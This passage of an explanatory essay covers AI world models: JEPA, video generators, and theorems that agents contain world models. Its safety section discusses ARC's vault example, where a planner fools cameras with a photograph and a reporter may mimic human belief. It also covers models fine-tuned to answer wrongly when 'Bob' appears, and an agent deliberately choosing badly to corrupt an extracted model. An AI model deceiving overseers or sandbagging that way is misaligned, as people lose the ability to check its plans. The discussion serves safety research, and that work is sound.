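A weaker version of the argument still holds. Toby Ord, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), found that METR's earlier results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute of a task. That gives the same exponential decline, but e is now the chance of an error that the agent doesn't repair. This chance has been falling. On Ord's model, an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time, about the best in March 2025, would complete an eight-hour task 0.4% of the time. An agent that completes 27-hour tasks half the time would complete it 81% of the time. METR has changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is rough, but the formula sets no fixed limit on the length of task an agent can complete.

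Prediction errors also accumulate in LeCun's preferred systems as a plan gets longer, according to *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote. The paper's remedy is to carry out the first few actions, look at the world again and make a new plan, which is close to what a coding agent does when it runs its program.

### How JEPA works

LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022. It is based on the observation that much of what a camera records is unpredictable and unimportant. Nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move in the wind, but a network trained to predict pixels is penalized for each leaf it gets wrong. JEPA instead predicts a compressed representation of what comes next, which can omit details like the movement of leaves.

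Training uses pairs of observations, such as two successive video frames with a robot's action between them. One encoder turns the first frame, oₜ, into a list of numbers. A second encoder, often a copy of the first, does the same for the next frame, oₜ₊₁. The predictor receives the first list and the action aₜ and estimates the second list. Training reduces the squared distance between the estimate and the real thing:

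loss = ‖pred(enc(oₜ), aₜ) − enc(oₜ₊₁)‖²

A JEPA's encoder is meant to represent the state, and its predictor is a transition model, so a JEPA that works has a world model in both senses.

This loss has a useless solution in which the encoders produce the same numbers for every frame, so the predictor is always right and the loss is zero. Researchers call this collapse, and they have several ways to prevent it. Meta's V-JEPA models make the second encoder a slow-moving average of the first and don't adjust it directly to reduce the loss. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues say the theory behind it remains limited. Other systems take an encoder already trained for another purpose and freeze it.

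LeWorldModel (LeWM) has only 15 million parameters, and all its parts are trained together. A second term in the loss pushes the representations to spread out in a bell-shaped cloud. To check the shape, the program projects the cloud onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether the values along each one follow a bell curve, so a model that gave every input the same representation would fail every test.

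To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and then searches through sequences of actions much as PlaNet did. It scores each sequence by how close the predicted outcome comes to the encoded goal, rather than by predicted reward, and after each round it samples again near the best sequences. Somebody has to supply the goal picture. For the tests in *RoboJEPA* (2026), researchers made one by running a preset robot motion and placing the object in the grasping position by hand.

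### What JEPA can do, and where it breaks

Assran and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test on real robots in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, without action data, by hiding parts of each clip and predicting the representation of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings, along with data on the arm's movements.

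The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that had contributed none of the training data. The arm always reached a target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up and placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 65%, but these trials were easier in one respect, because the researchers supplied pictures of intermediate steps as well as the goal. They also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

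The results of *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) fit LeCun's argument that it is better to predict representations than pixels. The study compared encoders by freezing each one, training the same kind of predictor on top and using it to plan in a simulated manipulation environment. With corrupted or partly covered images, planning succeeded in 83 of 180 episodes using the encoder from V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of V-JEPA 2, and in one using VideoMAEv2, which had learned by reconstructing pixels. The encoders also had different training data, so the training objective may not explain the entire gap.

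Small changes can still sharply reduce these systems' success rates. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), another paper LeCun co-authored, tested LeWM on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. LeWM succeeded 94% of the time in situations like those in its training data. In a separate test, its success rate fell from 50.8% in unaltered scenes to 6% when the background changed colour. Two other world models' success rates also fell. *AdaJEPA* (2026) reduces this brittleness by continuing to adjust the model during use, which nearly doubled success with unfamiliar shapes.

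*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) explains a failure that involves no change of scene. The researchers built a pushing task with several small objects and trained LeWM on it. LeWM solved only 3 of 1,200 trials, compared with 98% on Push-T. Probes could find neither the pusher nor the objects in its representation, and its forecasts were no better than assuming nothing would change.

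The cause was the training objective. Under random actions, the small objects moved 24 to 50 times less than the block in Push-T, because the pusher rarely hit them. A representation could therefore ignore them and still predict almost as accurately. The objective's term for preventing collapse didn't help, since it requires only that representations vary, and they can vary with things the agent can't control. When Strohm and colleagues made more of the frame respond to actions, the unmodified LeWM's success rate rose from 0.5% to 53%.

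They also tried to fix this by adding a small network during training that used the representations of two successive frames to predict which action had been taken. The encoder therefore had to keep information about whatever the action changed. The overall success rate rose to 35%, mostly from trials in which the pusher only had to move to a target. The rate was 16% on the harder pushing trials, while a hand-written program with access to the simulator's true state solved all of them.

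JEPA's main advantage over pixel prediction is that it can discard detail, but here it discarded the objects. One response, *Slot-JEPA* (2026), builds objects into the representation. It succeeded in 86.1% of 108 simulated robot-arm cases, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. On tasks that required placing an object, the rates were 76.7% and zero. Building in objects brings JEPA a little closer to Marcus's definition, which requires representations of particular things.

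### Video generators as world simulators

OpenAI took the opposite approach with Sora, which generates the video itself. In its 2024 report, *Video generation models as world simulators*, OpenAI argued that larger video generators could lead to general-purpose simulators of the physical world. Sora could keep a person consistent while the camera moved around them, which OpenAI considered an early sign of simulation. OpenAI also admitted that Sora got basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering.

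Sora produced a clip from a prompt, and the user couldn't intervene while it ran. Users can steer Google DeepMind's Genie models. The first, from 2024, learned from unlabelled videos of platform games and had to infer the players' possible actions. Genie 3, from August 2025, generates a scene at 24 frames a second as the user moves through it and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. Nvidia's Cosmos, also from 2025, is a family of video models for developers of robots and self-driving cars. Because these systems predict the next frames from earlier frames and a user's input, they are transition models over images.

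World Labs introduced Atlas in September 2026. According to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), it accepts text, images, depth maps and exact camera positions and produces up to a minute of video or a three-dimensional reconstruction. From 24 frames of phone video, it can reconstruct a large space and generate what a robot's cameras would see while moving through it. It controls camera position more precisely than any other input. It is therefore mainly a model of how a scene looks from different places, and less a model of what happens when someone pushes something, although World Labs says it also helps build simulations of objects being handled.

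In the company's own comparison, human raters judged that Atlas followed a camera path better than rival models 75% to 94% of the time. The comparison favoured Atlas because the rivals don't accept camera positions and received the path in words. It measured camera control, not physics. World Labs had earlier raised $1 billion, as reported in The Decoder's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises one billion dollars for "spatial intelligence"*, and released a scene generator called Marble. The chipmaker AMD agreed in September to buy the company for $8.2 billion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li*.

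### Do video generators learn physical laws?

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulations of balls that rolled at constant speed, collided or flew through the air. They gave each generator the first three frames of a video and measured whether the balls in its continuation followed the laws of motion.

The generators were very accurate for speeds and sizes within the range of the training videos. Outside that range their errors were many times larger, and neither bigger models nor more data fixed this. They seemed to copy the most similar training example. When the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares, a blue ball turned into a blue square, because the generator matched by colour before shape. Training on more combinations of objects did help. In scenes with several kinds of object, the share of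 physically abnormal videos fell from 67% to 10% as the number of training combinations rose from 6 to 60. Sora's successors were trained on far more combinations, but they may still have to generate speeds and forces outside their training data.

*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed et al., 2025) tests video models against real footage. Its benchmark, Physics-IQ, contains 66 filmed events, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. A model is given the beginning of an event and generates the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real recording in where, when and how much things move, and 100% means it matches as closely as a second take of the same event would. The best model in the original study scored 29.5%. Sora scored 10% even though its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones, so how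 real a model's videos look is largely separate from how accurately it predicts motion.

Scores have risen since then. Yuan and colleagues (2026) reached 62.6% in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*. They used V-JEPA 2 to measure how predictable each candidate video was and steered the generator towards the more predictable ones. The generator could evidently produce more physically realistic videos than it usually did, and a JEPA could identify them.

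LeCun objects to all these systems on the grounds that generating a realistic video is different from understanding what an action will cause. A generator needs to produce only one of many plausible continuations, while a robot needs to know what will follow from a particular push and doesn't need the pixels of the wallpaper. The experiment with the small objects complicates the point about wallpaper, because a network can also discard details the robot needs.

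The best reply to the first point is that a video generator can take actions as input, which lets researchers test control. Dreamer 4 passed such a test in *Minecraft* with a model that generates video in response to a player's actions. On real robots the evidence favours LeCun, though it comes from his former employer. Assran and colleagues planned with both V-JEPA 2 and a version of Cosmos. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action, while Cosmos took four minutes and never completed a pick-and-place task. Video generation has become much faster since then, and World Labs' *Research & Insights* lists a real-time version of Atlas from November 2026. But a planner of this kind has to generate hundreds of possible futures before each move, while a person exploring a scene needs only one at a time.

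## Why world models matter to AI safety

Several proposals for making AI systems safe depend on a world model that people can examine. People would use it to check a system's plan before the system carries it out, or to find out what the system expects to happen. Dreamer and V-JEPA 2 have such a model because their designers built one in. Many other agents have no separate part that predicts anything. These proposals would be much less useful if the most capable agents turned out not to need a world model.

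### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) was an early attempt to prove that a good regulator needs a model of what it regulates. A regulator is anything that acts to keep outcomes steady, such as the controller of a heater. In that example, the weather has a state S, the controller chooses an action R, and together they determine the room temperature Z. The paper defines a regulator as optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible, meaning that the temperature is as predictable as it can be.

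The simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state, or R = h(S). Suppose a controller sometimes turned the heater on and sometimes left it off in exactly the same weather. If the two actions led to different room temperatures, the controller wouldn't be optimal, because it could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the action with the more common result. If they led to the same temperature, the random choice would be pointless.

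Conant and Ashby call any such regulator a model of the system. This is a very weak sense of the word, because h can be constant. In a house so well insulated that the weather makes no difference, a heater that is always off would count as a model of the weather. They acknowledge that a more complicated regulator can be just as good without being a model.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth called the title and summary of the original theorem paper possibly the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. He pointed out that the proof gives the regulator the state directly, so it never has to work anything out. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy adds that low entropy is an odd standard of success. If a city's streets tend to fill with rubbish, a cleaning service that fights this will succeed on some days and fail on others, while one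 that does nothing will produce the same filthy streets every day and so count as the better regulator.

Wentworth's fix is to have the information arrive in two stages. For example, a robot might tour a flat in the morning, store a record M of its observations X, and later have to fetch whatever its owner requests without looking round again. If the owner only ever wants cups, the robot can forget the plates, but if the owner might want anything, it has to remember where everything is. Wentworth assumes that the robot makes optimal decisions, that it stores as little as possible, and that any two different beliefs about the flat would lead to different actions for at least one request. Under those conditions, M contains exactly the information in P(S | X), the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the flat's possible states S after the tour.

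This is a world model in a much stronger sense, because it represents states and the robot has to hold it in memory. The storage condition only rules out surplus information, so a robot that remembered more would still have the model. The condition that decisions be optimal is harder to meet, and no real agent meets it.

### Agents that adapt to changes

Later theorems allow for imperfect agents. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must know to keep making good decisions when its environment changes. Suppose an agent uses a barometer to decide whether to take an umbrella, and low readings correlate with rain in its data. If somebody sets the needle by hand, the agent should ignore the reading, and if the climate becomes drier, it should take the umbrella less often. To adapt correctly to both changes, the agent has to treat the weather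 as the cause of the reading, not the reverse.

Richens and Everitt proved that an observer who knows the agent's best policy under every mixture of such changes can recover a causal model of everything that affects its success. The observer mixes two changes in different proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent's decision flips. The method works in almost all environments, and the exceptions are finely balanced ones. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall.

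However, the theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment. This holds for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, since the choice doesn't change the weather, but it fails for a robot whose actions change the situations it faces next.

### Reading a transition model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025; conference version titled *General agents need world models*) extended the argument to agents that act on the world. The paper assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where every state can be reached from every other and transition probabilities never change. The agent observes the state fully, never acts randomly, and accepts goals made of several steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal can also offer alternative sequences, and completing either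 one counts as success.

Two numbers describe how competent the agent is. The depth n is the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle. The failure rate δ limits how badly it does at them: for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The theorem states that an observer can then estimate any transition probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

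|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P̂ is the estimate.

For example, suppose a robot is on a slippery floor, where the action RIGHT succeeds from a certain square with a probability of 0.7, but the observer doesn't know that probability. The robot must attempt the move ten times, returning to the square after each attempt. Before it starts, it must choose between an action that commits it to succeeding at most k times and one that commits it to succeeding more than k times. It achieves its goal only if the number of successes matches its commitment. The observer asks which action the robot would choose for different values of k.

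| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than k |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than k |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most k |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most k |

The best choice switches between k = 6 and k = 7, so the true probability must be between about 0.64 and 0.74. The observer has learned this without watching any attempts, and goals with more attempts would narrow the range.

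An imperfect robot might switch in the wrong place. Choosing wrongly at k = 7 would cut its chance of success from 62% to 38%, about three-fifths of the best possible chance. A robot with a failure rate of 0.4 can make this mistake, and the observer would then see the switch one step late, but a robot with a failure rate of 0.2 can't, because it has to achieve at least four-fifths of the best possible chance.

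The bound becomes tight for agents that can handle long goals. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.07 at a depth of 100 and 0.02 at a depth of 1,000. Even for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, the error is at most 0.07 at a depth of 1,000. But the bound is much less useful for rare events. With P = 0.001, δ = 0.2 and a depth of 1,000, the maximum error is 0.0016, which is larger than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that agents needn't learn such transitions. This is a serious gap for safety because accidents are often rare transitions.

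The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. If a robot cares only about its next step, and RIGHT reaches the goal with probability 0.7 and LEFT with probability 0.2, it chooses RIGHT. It would do the same if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.6. It needs to know which action is better but not by how much, and Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent's choices give no useful bound on the probabilities when it is this short-sighted. The ten-attempt goals are different because each value of k compares the probability with a new threshold.

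They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption. Still, as the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error in the recovered model fell at about the rate the theorem predicts.

### How much of the world an agent has to model

Several papers from 2026 weaken the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that act randomly or see only part of the state, and shows that far fewer goals are enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average. It also proves that an agent with incomplete observations needs a memory that distinguishes situations with different futures. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can prove that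 an agent must represent a distinction its goals never test.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that the original assumption is too strong. They prove that if an imperfect agent's choices depend only on its goal and the current state, then for any failure rate below 1, some sufficiently deep goal makes the agent do worse than that rate allows. The 2025 theorem still holds, because it applies at a fixed depth, but no single failure rate covers such an agent at every depth. The theorem alone therefore doesn't guarantee an ever more accurate model as goals get deeper. The model may still improve, as it did on average in the experiments by Richens and colleagues. Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. They prove that the error for a certified transition shrinks as those goals get deeper and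 the failure rate falls. However, their algorithm needs the true probability as an input, so it can only confirm that an agent has learned something people already know.

An agent with limited abilities may need only a limited model. According to *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026), an agent that can reliably carry out a set of instructions, such as picking up any uncovered block on a table, must be able to predict the results of the actions involved. It may know nothing about the rest of the table. An agent with a single goal reveals even less about its world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for one reward contains n log m bits of information about a world with n states and m actions. For 54 states and four actions, that is 108 bits, whereas a complete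 list of where every action leads could take more than 1,200.

### Whether the model is inside the agent

Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states a stronger limit: the agent's competent responses imply the extracted model, but the theorem doesn't establish how, or whether, the agent represents it. An observer could extract the transition probabilities from a vast lookup table that listed the right choice for every goal, even though no part of the table predicts anything.

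Richens and colleagues reply that a network's policy is a function of its activations, so the activations must contain the information too. That's correct, but information can be present in a form that nobody can easily read. The theorem doesn't guarantee the simple function that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition requires. A real network is likely to have some kind of internal model, because it is too small to be a lookup table for every possible goal. But this argument relies on the network's limited size and isn't part of the theorem, which covers agents of any size.

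A world model extracted from an agent might be enough for some safety purposes. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could use it to audit an agent that understands its environment better than they do. But their method requires the observer to name the relevant states and set goals in terms of them, and it assumes the agent is competent at all of those goals. If the agent deliberately chose badly on some of them, that assumption would fail and the extracted model could be wrong.

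### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a harder version of the problem. In its example, a diamond sits in a vault full of cameras and machinery so complicated that only an AI can operate it. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the current camera images and a proposed series of actions to forecast what the cameras will show. Another part searches for actions that lead the predictor to forecast images of the diamond still in place.

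This search could find a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. The forecast video would look perfect, but the predictor might represent the theft internally, because forecasting the video required working out where the thief, the diamond and the photograph would go. In that case it has a world model in both senses, representing states and predicting changes. The diamond's owners would want to read that model because the video would not show them the theft.

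ARC considers training a second network, the reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's activations. People would ask whether the diamond is in the vault and train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator reports what the predictor represents about the diamond, while the human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers match in every case that people can judge correctly. They differ when the photograph is there, but people can't label those cases correctly because the photograph fools them too.

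More examples of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. A few labelling mistakes would even favour the human simulator, because it would reproduce them, while the direct translator would be penalized for correct answers. ARC considered penalizing complicated reporters, on the theory that simulating a person is complicated. But translation could be even more complicated if the predictor represents the world in a very unfamiliar way. ARC found counterexamples to each of its proposals and offered prizes for better proposals.

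A probe is a small reporter, so the problem applies to probes too. Researchers avoided it with Othello-GPT because a program could calculate the true board for every training example. Alex Mallen and colleagues created an intermediate case in 2023 by fine-tuning language models to answer certain questions wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could still usually recover the right answer. Their best method closed 89% of the gap in accuracy between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% when the questions were harder than those used to train the probe. This is encouraging, but people knew the right answers in these experiments, which nobody does in ARC's worst case.

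Extracting a model from behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. Nayebi points out that when an agent sees only part of the state, different hidden dynamics can produce identical behaviour on every goal up to a given depth. For example, if the cameras are the only evidence, a real diamond and a perfect photograph of one can lead to the same behaviour. Cifuentes's extension to partial observation avoids this difficulty because, as Nayebi notes, it still defines the goals in terms of fully observed states. Using it here would require someone who could check whether the real diamond was there.

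### Finding human concepts in a machine's model

The direct translator also requires the predictor to have something that corresponds to "the diamond is in the vault". The predictor might instead track atoms, or quantities no person has ever thought of. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in such a model corresponds to a human concept. This can be hard even when the model contains all the information. If a machine replaced the diamond's atoms one by one with identical atoms, a model of atoms could describe the process perfectly without settling whether the owner still had the same diamond.

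Research with probes usually starts with an assumption about what the model represents. In Li and colleagues' equation, the experimenter has to choose φ, the simplified picture of the world. Researchers could relabel Othello-GPT's discs as "mine" and "yours" only because they already understood the game. The same choice arises with Richens and Everitt's causal models. One open question listed in *Math for AI safety* is whose variables a recovered model uses.

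Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers some hope, because it holds that the world itself favours certain concepts, so many different kinds of learner will arrive at them. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature, pressure and volume summarise almost everything about them that matters a few metres away. Wentworth and David Lorell later made the idea more exact. Suppose someone flips a biased coin 2,000 times. Either half of the flips is enough to estimate the bias, and once the bias is known, one half gives no further information about the other. They argue that different learners should be able to translate a summary with both properties into each other's terms.

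There is some evidence for this. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) compared vision models with language models and found that better models tended to agree more about which things are similar. Agreement was still low, reaching only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and the paper left open how much of the gap was noise. Nayebi proves that two nearly optimal agents must draw the same distinctions if neither keeps any unnecessary ones, but the proof covers only distinctions that matter to the tasks they share.

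That condition may not hold. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts the view that there is one correct structure with the view that a good representation captures whatever matters to a creature's goals. On the second view, a bat and a bee would share concepts where their ways of life overlap and differ elsewhere. Networks can learn different representations even from the same data. For example, Liu and colleagues' Newtonian network and their ellipse-fitting network differed mainly in how many past positions they received.

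Even if the hypothesis is right, it wouldn't by itself solve the vault problem. "There is a diamond" and "a person would think there is a diamond" are both natural concepts, and a predictor trained on enough human behaviour would probably have both. The hypothesis makes it more likely that the direct translator exists and is simple, but people would still need a way to tell it from the human simulator.

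### Proofs about a world model

Some researchers would avoid reading an AI's own model and use a separate one that people can check. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts. The world model predicts how an AI system's actions will affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound, connecting the two. For a proposed policy π, the verifier might show that

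P(unacceptable outcome | π, M) ≤ ε

for every model M in some set. The system may act only if ε is low enough. The AI that proposes the policy can be a black box, because the proof doesn't depend on how it works.

A safety proof based on a set of models may not hold in the real world, because the models may be wrong. If the proven bound on the risk is ε and the probability that none of the models is correct is η, the bound on the real risk is ε + η. A proof that the risk is one in a million is therefore worth very little if there's a 1% chance that the models omit something important. In a 2024 post on LessWrong, Andrew Dickson argued that nobody could build models of biology or society accurate enough for the guarantees that some advocates of this approach had promised. Powerful optimization makes the problem worse because a planner may exploit the model's errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber's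 *Doom* agent did.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the model. They reply that the model can be cautious, covering a range of possibilities where the facts are uncertain, and that it needs to describe only the system's task. While the system runs, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with events and hand control to a simpler, safer controller if the two don't match. They argue that other approaches also rely on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets people inspect its assumptions.

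This is a good reply for narrow tasks. But the more possibilities a cautious model includes, the more useful plans the verifier must reject. A monitor also helps only if the disagreement shows up before the damage is done.

How accurate a model must be depends on the decision. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that an arbitrarily small error in predicted transitions can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal actions, while a large error about something irrelevant may do no harm. They therefore replace a known plan with a new one only if the new plan's predicted advantage exceeds the possible errors in the two plans' values combined. If a model predicts an advantage of 8 points and could be wrong by 3 points about each plan, the true advantage is at least 2. If it could be wrong by 5 points about each, the new plan might be worse, so the system should keep the old one.

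This rule was tested on three sets of tasks in which language models use software tools. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, succeeded 63% of the time on average without the world model and 51% when it always followed the world model. When it followed the world model only if the predicted advantage was large enough, it succeeded 92% of the time. The estimates of possible error came from earlier tasks, so the statistical guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble them. That may not be the case when a capable agent does something for the first time.

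The theorem by Richens and colleagues suggests that people could also get a world model for this approach by extracting one from a capable agent. But the theorem's error bound is weakest for rare transitions, which the model must get right for a safety proof to hold.

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. ARIA has also funded more basic theory, including Cifuentes's paper. Safeguarded AI's original plan was to build software for writing world models and specifications, use AI to produce policies with proofs, and test them in areas such as electricity grids and supply chains. Grids suit this approach because engineers already have good models of them and know which outcomes they want to prevent, whereas nobody has a comparable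 model of how millions of people will act on a chatbot's advice.
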